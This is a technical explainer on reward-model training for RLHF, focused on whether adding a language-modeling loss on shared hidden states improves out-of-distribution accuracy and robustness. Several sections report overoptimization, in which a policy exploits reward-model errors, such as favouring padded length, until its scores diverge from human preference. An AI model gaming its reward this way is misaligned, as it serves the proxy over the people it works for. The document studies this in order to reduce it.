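# Language-modeling losses and hidden-state regularization in reward model training

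## What is a reward model, and why keep its language head?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on human judgments when no program can check whether an answer is good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow users' requests, collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

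Reward models are used because human judgment is slow and expensive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used at most 60,000 human-labeled samples for its reward model, while the language model being trained generated 2 million responses. The reward model scored the responses that no person read.

Researchers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a score. A variant keeps both layers and continues training the network to predict text while it learns to score responses. Researchers hope this preserves knowledge that helps the network judge unfamiliar responses, and makes its scores harder to exploit.

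### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its layers turn each token, together with the tokens before it, into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors from the last of these layers are called hidden states. A further layer, the language head, turns each hidden state into next-token probabilities. In this report, "features" means any information in a hidden state that an output layer can read off, such as the tone of a passage or whether a sum is correct.

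For concreteness, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its language head is therefore a table of about 64 million weights. To get a reward model they put a different layer in its place, a reward head that multiplies the hidden state by 1,280 weights and adds up the result:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state and w the weights of the reward head. Pretraining does not produce values for w, so w is initialized randomly.

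Later work kept the design. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues added a randomly initialized linear head to a model they had already trained to write summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model made from a fine-tuned language model "with the final unembedding layer removed". "Unembedding layer" is another name for the language head. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) still replaces the language head with a single linear layer.

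The reward head normally takes only the last token's hidden state as input. Each hidden state depends on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last reflects the whole response. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) treats this vector, taken after training, as the model's representation of the preference. Training changes the layers beneath the head as well as the head itself, and those deeper changes may cause problems.

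### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The standard loss takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. For one pair it is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model treats the difference between the scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the chosen response.

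If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, and the reward model assigns a probability of σ(1), or about 73%, to the human's label. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. A score has no meaning on its own until somebody fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

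Human comparison data is scarce relative to pretraining text, and a large network can memorize it. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They then processed all the pairs from each prompt together, which helped. But training on a small dataset can still overwrite the model's extensive pretrained knowledge, which is the motivation for an added loss.

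### The language-modeling loss

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the usual definition of the loss behind pretraining, the negative log-probability of a sequence of tokens. Since a language model predicts one token at a time, the loss is a sum over positions:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to 2.53. The token with probability 0.2 contributes nearly two thirds of that total.

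The language-modeling loss is called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) loss when it is applied only to good responses. Details of the calculation vary. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports better results from computing the loss only on response tokens, not prompt tokens. Its training loss sums the per-token losses, while its comparisons between responses average them so that long responses aren't penalized for their length.

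A language-modeling loss trains the network at many more positions than the Bradley–Terry loss does. The Bradley–Terry loss gives one number per pair, computed from two hidden states, while a language-modeling loss on a 200-token response has 200 terms, one for each prediction. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, shows how little ordinary reward training constrains the positions it doesn't score. He trained reward models from seven base models in the standard way, then had them compare pairs of responses using only the first half of each. Accuracy was between 48% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. When he added his own losses on the intermediate scores, accuracy on the same halves reached up to 88.9%, so the halves contained information that the standard models weren't using.

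### Two heads on the same hidden states

Nothing forces a developer to throw the language head away. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, draw the alternative plainly: one pretrained network, with a reward head and a language head on top that both read its hidden states. Training minimizes a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \mu L_{\text{LM}}$$

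in which the language-modeling loss covers the preferred response and μ is the regularization weight. With the two examples above and μ = 0.1, the total is 0.31 + 0.25, or about 0.57. The choice of μ matters a lot, since a summed language-modeling loss on a response of several hundred tokens can easily exceed 100 while the reward loss sits below 1.

Training computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The reward head gets a gradient only from the reward loss, and the language head only from the language-modeling loss. The network beneath them gets the sum of both gradients.

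With a linear reward head w and a score difference of Δ between the chosen and rejected responses, the reward loss pushes the last hidden state of the chosen response in the direction of w and that of the rejected response in the opposite direction, both with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(Δ). Every push therefore lies along a single line, which is random at the first training step and unrelated to what the network learned in pretraining. These early pushes may damage the pretrained hidden states, a problem called feature distortion. The language-modeling loss pushes the hidden state at every predicted position toward the language head's vector for the token that actually came next and away from the vectors of tokens to which the model wrongly gave high probability. Those vectors come from pretraining, so this loss helps anchor the hidden states, although it still allows any change that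 doesn't affect the text predictions.

After training, the reward head alone computes the score, so a developer can delete the language head without reducing accuracy or speed. The only remaining reason to keep it is that its predictions show whether the network can still produce text.

Other work has combined text prediction with RLHF, but the results don't necessarily apply here. InstructGPT's developers mixed pretraining text into the last stage of training to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks, but they were training the language model that writes the responses, not the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the reward model and the response-writing model in one network with several heads. They thought joint training might keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. They gave up after several attempts and blamed the imbalance between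 60,000 samples for one task and 2 million for the other. A language-modeling loss on the preference data avoids that imbalance because the same examples supply both losses.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The simplest measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on pairs whose prompts or responses differ from the training data. How different they must be is a matter of judgment, and researchers use different standards.

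In an early example, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time. Disagreement between people limits how high this kind of accuracy can go, so a gain of two or three points can matter more than its size suggests.

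### Optimizing against the score

Using a reward model tests it more severely than a test set does. Most of the experiments use reward models in one of two ways.

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Increasing n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

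Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the weights. The language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses, and the algorithm adjusts it in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

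The fraction is the probability that the policy π gives a response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. If a response has become 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

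The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates human preference. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against an early reward model and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization made the summaries better. Heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is called overoptimization, the point at which raising the score no longer improves true quality, or lowers it. A policy might, for example, exploit the reward model's errors about length by padding its summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time.

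Human judgments at every stage of optimization cost too much for most studies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true preferences. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, which the study used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. During optimization against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. This method is cheap and exact, but the gold model has errors of its own, and people might not agree with its scores.

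For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give 1.8 and 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, give 10. With d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score fits

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α sets the early gain, β (unrelated to the penalty coefficient above) sets how fast the gain erodes, and the peak comes at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of the d inside the brackets. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from this pattern, and asks how far a developer should let the policy move given the number of comparisons behind the proxy.

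In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from the reward model's errors, but removing those errors requires changing the reward model.

### The claim under examination

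*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that adding a text-generation loss on the shared hidden states improves the reward model. It reports higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy and less overoptimization for its method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). The argument depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

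The first is that the added loss preserves the model's ability to generate text. This is easy to check by running the language head on text from outside the preference data and comparing its loss with the original model's. A low loss on the chosen responses alone would not be enough evidence, since the network could have learned those responses and forgotten how to model other text.

Next, keeping the ability to generate text has to preserve features that are useful for judging responses. This is the hardest of the four to test, because predicting the next word and judging a whole answer might use different features. Evidence would have to come from the hidden states, or from experiments that preserve generative ability to different degrees and check whether the quality of the scores changes with it.

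The third claim is that those features raise OOD accuracy. A fair test compares reward models trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs, with and without the extra loss. It also includes a model trained with a different regularizer. Almost any regularizer may reduce overfitting when a large network is trained on little data, so a gain over an unregularized reward model doesn't show that text prediction caused it.

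Last, the same features should make the reward model harder to exploit, so that the gold score, or better still human judgment, keeps rising under optimization that would make it fall with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a test set holds a fixed collection of responses, whereas an optimizer searches for responses that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues did suspect that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, and they found "some weak evidence" for this.

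## What did the first experiments with a language-modeling loss find?

Researchers were adding a language-modeling loss to scoring models by 2021, three years before GRM and for different reasons. OpenAI researchers expected that learning how solutions are written would help a model judge them. Anthropic researchers used the loss to help training on one kind of comparison carry over to another. Both groups reported that the loss helped, but they plotted the gain without stating its size. Cheng and colleagues published full tables in 2023, and their results were much less encouraging.

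### Verifiers for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained language models to check answers to grade-school math problems. They first trained one model, the generator, for two passes over 7,500 problems with human-written solutions, then had it write 100 attempts at each problem. An attempt counted as correct if it reached the right final answer, even by faulty reasoning. They then trained a second model, the verifier, for one pass over these labeled attempts. At test time the generator wrote 100 attempts at a new problem and the verifier picked one, which is best-of-n sampling with n = 100. A 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

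A verifier is similar to a reward model, but it is trained on attempts individually labeled right or wrong rather than on preference pairs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore minimized the squared difference between score and label instead of a Bradley–Terry loss. If a correct attempt has the label 1 and the verifier gives it 0.7, the loss is 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

The verifier also has no separate reward head. Before a language head produces probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verifier and read the score from its logit:

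$$s_t = a z_t + b$$

Here z_t is the reserved token's logit at position t, and a and b are learned numbers that scale and shift it. The language head computes z_t by multiplying the hidden state by the reserved token's row of weights, so the score is a linear function of the hidden state, as with an ordinary reward head. The other logits can still be used to predict text. The verifier gives a score after every token of the solution.

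Human-written solutions made up half of the verifier's training data. Each problem had 100 labeled attempts but only one written solution, so the equal mix repeated every written solution 100 times. The total loss was the unweighted sum of the verifier loss and the language-modeling loss, and both excluded the question tokens.

Cobbe and colleagues tested this joint objective by training one verifier with both losses and another with only the verifier loss, then comparing how many test problems each solved. They call the language-modeling loss "a strict improvement" and find this intuitive, since learning the language of the solutions should help a verifier tell good ones from bad ones. Consistent with this explanation, a verifier that started from the generator's weights, which had already been trained on the solutions, did slightly better than one that started from the original pretrained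 model.

In Cobbe and colleagues' account, the verifier gains by learning more about how people write solutions to these problems. Later work on reward models relies on a different explanation, that the loss helps the model keep what it already knew. Repeating 7,500 solutions 100 times would be an odd way to preserve a general ability to model text. When the same researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter generator on the solutions for 100 passes, it quickly began to overfit on the test set. The verifier's text predictions may have overfit too, but the language-modeling loss still helped.

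The ablation doesn't separate the effect of text prediction from that of regularization in general either. Cobbe and colleagues ran it without dropout, a standard regularizer that switches off random parts of a network during training. In other experiments, they found that 20% dropout clearly improved verifiers that score only the finished solution, which otherwise overfit quickly. Scoring every token had much the same effect. Both changes reduced overfitting without involving text generation, and these experiments don't show how much the language-modeling loss would add to a verifier that already had dropout.

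The joint objective didn't prevent overoptimization. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of solved problems rose until the generator wrote about 400 attempts per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. By the best-of-n formula, 400 samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 5. The fall is better evidence of overoptimization than a gold reward model can give, because the answer to a math problem is either right or wrong. But there was no matching search with a verifier trained without the language-modeling loss, so the loss may have delayed the peak or made no difference to it.

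### One network that generates and ranks

Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and the verifier separate to stop the generator from overfitting. *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), a concurrent paper, puts both into one network. The network is a multilingual version of BART, a pretrained model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. It writes solutions as bare expressions, such as 25 × 12 / 20, rather than sentences. A small classifier reads the decoder's hidden state at the last token and predicts whether the expression is correct. The total loss is again an unweighted sum, here of the loss for generating the correct expression and the loss for classifying candidates.

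Some candidates are the generator's ten most probable expressions, and a program makes the others by editing the correct expression, for example by swapping two operands or deleting a number. Shen and colleagues built a new set of candidates after every training pass, so the ranker kept training on the generator's latest mistakes.

On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese math problems, the full system solved 85.4% of the test set, compared with 83.2% for a separately trained generator and ranker. Joint training improved the generator, which solved 83.4% without a ranker, compared with 80.8% for the separately trained one. Shen and colleagues conclude that joint training also benefits ranking, but these results don't support that. The ranker added 2.0 points in the joint system and 2.4 in the separate one. The joint generator left fewer errors to fix, but even allowing for that, the two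 rankers did about equally well, each cutting errors by about one-eighth.

A second reason for caution is that the gain seems to have depended on a supply of new mistakes. When Shen and colleagues trained jointly but stopped renewing the candidates, accuracy fell to 83.1%, about the same as with separate training. Joint training provides new mistakes, but an ordinary reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't have them. So although *Generate & Rank* is an early example of the shared architecture, it is weak evidence that learning to generate makes a network a better judge.

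### Preference model pretraining

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* applied the idea to reward models, which it calls preference models. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so a typical fine-tuning dataset has only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, while public websites hold millions of judgments that people made for other reasons. In preference model pretraining (PMP), a network that has learned to predict text trains on these public comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss before it trains on the small dataset that the developer cares about.

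Most of the public data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers scored each answer by its upvotes on a logarithmic scale, added a point if the asker had accepted it, and paired answers with different scores. This gave 5.8 million pairs. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comment threads that differ only in the final comment, with the more upvoted comment marked as better. The last 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text marked as better.

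The original pairs trained the model to score a better answer, A, above a worse one, B. The researchers then replaced each pair with two binary pairs. In one, A labeled "GOOD" should score higher than A labeled "BAD". In the other, B labeled "BAD" should score higher than B labeled "GOOD". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on the binary pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the original rankings. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, they were about 2 points more accurate. The researchers suspect that a model has to partly unlearn a full ranking, such as one learned from Reddit upvotes, before it can learn a different ranking, while a good-or-bad distinction is easier to adapt.

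PMP itself helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. With 500 pairs, it significantly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models benefited less.

All of these results already include a language-modeling loss. During PMP, the model minimized the same weighted sum of two losses as before, but with a weight λ on the Bradley–Terry loss as well as the weight μ on the language-modeling loss. Both weights were 1, and the language-modeling loss covered the better sequence of each pair. Unlike the verifiers, this model learned to predict the text it was scoring, both the question and the answer. In the second of the binary pairs, the "better" sequence is answer B with the label "BAD", so the model also learned to write answers that people had voted down, when they had that label. The loss is therefore closer to language modeling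 on all of the comparison data than to the SFT loss, which uses only good responses.

### The four-way comparison

An appendix to the Anthropic paper compares four versions of the pretraining stage, each followed by the same fine-tuning, to test what the language-modeling loss contributes.

| Pretraining stage | λ | μ | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Baseline |
| Reward loss only | 1 | 0 | Better than the baseline with few samples, worse with more |
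| Language-modeling loss only | 0 | 1 | Similar to the baseline |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently better than the baseline, and better than either loss alone |

The plotted example pretrains on Reddit and fine-tunes on two tasks: Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of summary comparisons, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a described event. The researchers report the same pattern with all their other datasets. They describe the differences only in words, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction. They say the language-modeling loss "consistently" improved sample efficiency. In the caption, they describe the reward loss more negatively than in the main text, saying that reward-only pretraining is "typically worse" than skipping the stage.

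The design rules out the obvious explanation that the combined loss helped merely by exposing the model to more text from Reddit. If that were so, the model with only the language-modeling loss would have improved too, and it didn't. That isn't surprising, since its extra stage just continued ordinary pretraining. The improvement required training on the comparisons and text prediction together.

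Other experiments in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* show why text prediction can't replace the reward loss. The researchers fine-tuned some models only to imitate good responses, then scored each response by its average log-probability. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as comparing summaries, these models did far worse than reward models. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two did about equally well. In mathematics, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers did much better than plain fine-tuning. The Anthropic researchers suggest that their imitation models started out stronger because pretraining had included a lot of Python.

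The four-way comparison can't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes on human preferences with the reward loss alone, which is the usual practice and the one that GRM was designed to improve. All four models, including the baseline that skipped PMP, were fine-tuned with a language-modeling loss as well as the reward loss, with λ and μ both equal to 1. The experiment varied the loss only in the pretraining stage.

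The shared fine-tuning step may also have put the reward-only model at a disadvantage. During its pretraining stage, the hidden states changed but the language head didn't, because a reward loss sends no gradient to the language head. By the end, the head probably no longer fitted the hidden states well. Fine-tuning then added a language-modeling loss, which would have started high and strongly altered the hidden states while the model was learning a new set of preferences. This could explain some of the poor transfer even if the model's features were as good as the others'. Fine-tuning all four models again with μ = 0 would have shown whether it did.

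The transfer results measure how quickly a model adapts to new comparisons, because the researchers trained each model on examples of a task before testing it on that task. They don't measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is how well a model judges comparisons it has never trained on.

### The trivial-features hypothesis

The Anthropic researchers suspect this pattern arises because a model trained with only the reward loss tends to learn "trivial" features, such as the length of the text and the frequencies of its tokens. These features can help predict which Reddit comment got more votes but are little use for judging summaries. The researchers think predicting text forces the model to rely on more substantial features of the language.

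This hypothesis was the first version of the argument that later papers made for hidden-state regularization, and it is plausible. If popular answers tend to be longer, then length is the easiest thing for a reward model to learn, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss discourages it from relying on length alone. It also predicts the pattern in the table, where the reward-only model gains quickly from a crude rule but does worse once there is enough data to learn something better.

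But this was only a hypothesis. The appendix doesn't measure how strongly the scores depend on length, or whether that dependence shrinks when the language-modeling loss is present, so the transfer results are the only evidence for it there. The hypothesis is also harder to apply to the binary pairs, because both sequences in a pair contain the same answer and differ only in the label. To use length as a shortcut, a model would have to learn how it relates to the label, for instance that long answers go with "GOOD". That is possible, but less trivial than giving longer texts higher scores.

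Adding a language-modeling loss also may not stop a reward model from relying on a trivial feature such as length. The loss trains the network to keep information that helps predict the next token, but it doesn't penalize the reward head for ignoring that information and using length instead. At most it makes better features available, and the reward loss still determines which ones the score depends on. Later experiments tested this more directly.

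### Reuse without a new test

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used PMP in Anthropic's first large RLHF project. They call their training setup "identical" to the earlier one, which implies that PMP included the language-modeling loss. Their appendix on preference modeling gives the learning rates, the context lengths and the special token at the end of each text, but doesn't mention the loss. The paper is evidence that Anthropic trusted the recipe, but it doesn't test the recipe again.

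Reward models trained this way did well on some unfamiliar data. Their accuracy was 86% on a set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also gave significantly lower scores to harmful replies from a separate collection of adversarial dialogues, whose text was probably quite different from anything in their training data.

The reward models did badly elsewhere. In the worst example, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward models scored a fluent explanation with subtle errors much higher than a reply that said "I don't know". Bai and colleagues note that people had written the explanation, while the training data held only text from language models, and they conclude that their reward models aren't adversarially robust. They also report significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed the scores much higher than usual. As with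 the verifiers, there was no comparison with a model trained without the language-modeling loss, so the results show at most that having the loss somewhere in training wasn't enough to make a reward model safe to optimize against.

### Keeping general preferences in a customized reward model

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used the loss for a different purpose. They wanted reward models for particular settings, such as business or academic writing, that would still agree with people's general preferences. They worried that a model that first learns general preferences and then trains on a narrow set might forget the general ones.

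Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in two stages after ordinary pretraining. In the general stage, the model trained on about 91,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness released by Bai and colleagues. In the customized stage, it trained on preference pairs for one domain. To make those pairs, they had ChatGPT answer the same questions in the role of a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host or a poet. In the business domain, for example, the manager's answer is always preferred. These preferences are artificial and mostly concern style, but they provide a clean test of forgetting.

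The general stage raised average accuracy on the domain pairs from 77.9% to 83.1%, which supports the basic idea behind PMP with far less data. Cheng and colleagues also tried the language-modeling loss, which they call the imitation loss, in each stage separately, but it did not show the same clear benefit.

In the general stage, the language-modeling loss made the reward model worse. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness pairs fell from 72.8% to 72.2% with μ = 0.1 and to 71.5% with μ = 1. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers from a web-browsing model, it fell much further, from 64.0% to 59.3% and 57.8%. None of these three models had trained on WebGPT, so this was an early test of OOD accuracy. The test set has at most about 980 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, but a fall of 6 points is probably too large to be noise. Models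 built on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, showed a similar decline, from 64.0% to 62.0% and 59.8%.

Using the loss in the general stage also lowered accuracy after the customized stage. Averaged over the four domains, accuracy on the domain pairs was 83.1% when the general stage had not used the loss, 82.0% when it had used μ = 0.1 and 81.7% when it had used μ = 1. On another set of comparisons, whose responses GPT-4 had graded, the figures were 85.4%, 77.6% and 72.1%. Cheng and colleagues write that the loss in the general stage helped the model preserve its general preferences, by which they mean that accuracy on helpfulness fell less during customization. But it fell from a lower starting point and ended no higher than without the loss.

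This looks like the opposite of what *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports. In both experiments, a model trains on general comparisons with or without a language-modeling loss and then adapts to something narrower, but the setups differ in several ways that might matter. Anthropic used millions of pairs in the pretraining stage, in binary form, and kept the language-modeling loss on during fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 100,000 pairs in the usual form, and in this test they switched the loss off before customization. They suggest one possible cause, that predicting the text of the helpfulness and harmlessness data pulls the model away from other kinds of text. If so, a language-modeling loss on narrow text preserves less of the pretrained model than one might hope.

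The customized stage is where Cheng and colleagues recommend the loss. They say that with μ = 0.1 it "significantly" improves the preservation of general preferences at almost no cost to the domain preferences. Averages over the four domains, calculated from their results for the LLaMA model, give a weaker impression:

| Accuracy (%) | Before customization | Customized, no added loss | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 |
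|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.0 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Harmlessness | 72.5 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| WebGPT | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4 grades | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Domain pairs | – | 83.1 | 82.9 | 78.9 |

With μ = 0.1, the language-modeling loss raised helpfulness and harmlessness by about a tenth of a point and lowered accuracy on the GPT-4 grades. Cheng and colleagues base their claim on plots of accuracy over the course of training, so the loss may have helped partway through, but it had almost no effect by the end. There was little to preserve, since customization without the loss lowered helpfulness by less than 2 points and didn't lower harmlessness. Raising μ to 1 recovered nearly half of the drop in helpfulness but lowered domain accuracy, which customization was meant to improve, by more than 4 points.

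Adding more preference data worked at least as well as adding a language-modeling loss. When Cheng and colleagues added WebGPT and the GPT-4 comparisons to the general stage and used no language-modeling loss, the customized models averaged 71.6% on helpfulness and 73.2% on harmlessness, with 82.2% on the domain pairs. They also scored much higher on WebGPT and the GPT-4 comparisons, as expected, since they had trained on both.

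In these experiments, the loss gave its best result with Alpaca. With μ = 1 in the customized stage, average accuracy rose from 58.2% to 62.4% on WebGPT and from 89.0% to 90.6% on the GPT-4 grades. Harmlessness fell by 2 points and domain accuracy by 2.6. The gain on WebGPT was more than four times LLaMA's with the same loss and weight, and it isn't clear from Cheng and colleagues' results why.

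## How does the 2024 hidden-state regularization method work?

Cheng and colleagues' results gave little reason to expect much from a language-modeling loss in reward model training, but in 2024 Yang and colleagues arrived at a similar loss out of concern about feature distortion. They cite theory and computer vision experiments by Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that fine-tuning through a randomly initialized head can damage pretrained features and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Freezing the network and training only the head avoids this damage, but Yang and colleagues note in their slides for the NeurIPS conference that a frozen reward model underfits when data is plentiful. Their method, GRM, is meant to fine-tune the network while keeping the benefit of its pretrained features.

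### Two heads and a weighted loss

GRM has the two-headed architecture that Cheng and colleagues had already drawn. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{reg}}$$

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_reg is a loss on the language head's predictions and α is the regularization weight (unrelated to the α in Gao and colleagues' formula). Dividing everything by 1 − α gives the earlier form with μ = α/(1 − α), so for small α the two weights are practically the same.

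By default, the reward head has two layers. The first turns the hidden state into 1,024 numbers, a function called a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the second layer combines the rest into a score. On Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, this head has about 4.2 million weights, while a linear head has 4,096. The ordinary reward models in the experiments have linear heads, so the default GRM differs from them in both its head and its loss. Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head, which allows a cleaner comparison. The larger head is still randomly initialized, so its early pushes on the hidden states are still random, though they no longer all lie along one line.

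A developer could delete the language head after training, but the released 8-billion-parameter GRM keeps it. The model's Hugging Face download page, *GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg*, includes a custom model definition and sample code that discards the network's first two outputs and keeps the third, which is the score. There is also a version for people who want an ordinary reward model, which Hugging Face describes as the same network, frozen, with a newly trained linear head.

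### The three regularizers

Yang and colleagues tried three forms of L_reg, all computed on the same preference pairs as the reward loss. The most elaborate is the DPO loss. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

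$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_LM is the probability the language head assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy of the base model, and β is 0.1 by default. The formula is a Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π_LM/π_ref) as the score. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

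The DPO regularizer is an odd way to preserve the ability to generate text, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios and can fall while the network gives both responses less and less probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, report that ordinary DPO training can lower the probability of the chosen responses. The regularizer trains the hidden states on a second preference task, using a pretrained head rather than a random one. That might reduce feature distortion, but it doesn't directly reward good text prediction.

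The reference model takes up GPU memory, so Yang and colleagues also tried the loss without it:

$$L_{\text{DPO-noref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Dropping the reference model reduces memory use, but it also makes the loss depend on response length, because long texts are less probable than short ones. Suppose the language-modeling loss is 1 nat (natural-log unit) per token, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The log ratio is then −100, and with β = 0.1 the loss is about 10. With the lengths swapped, the loss is about 0.00005. Early in training, the regularizer therefore acts mainly on pairs in which the chosen response is longer, or less probable for some other reason, and has almost no effect on the rest.

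The third regularizer is an SFT loss, which uses only the chosen response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)\right)$$

The usual SFT loss is −log π_LM(y_c | x). Yang and colleagues added β and the sigmoid so that the same α would suit all three regularizers. They made the SFT regularizer their default because it uses the least compute and gave the most stable results.

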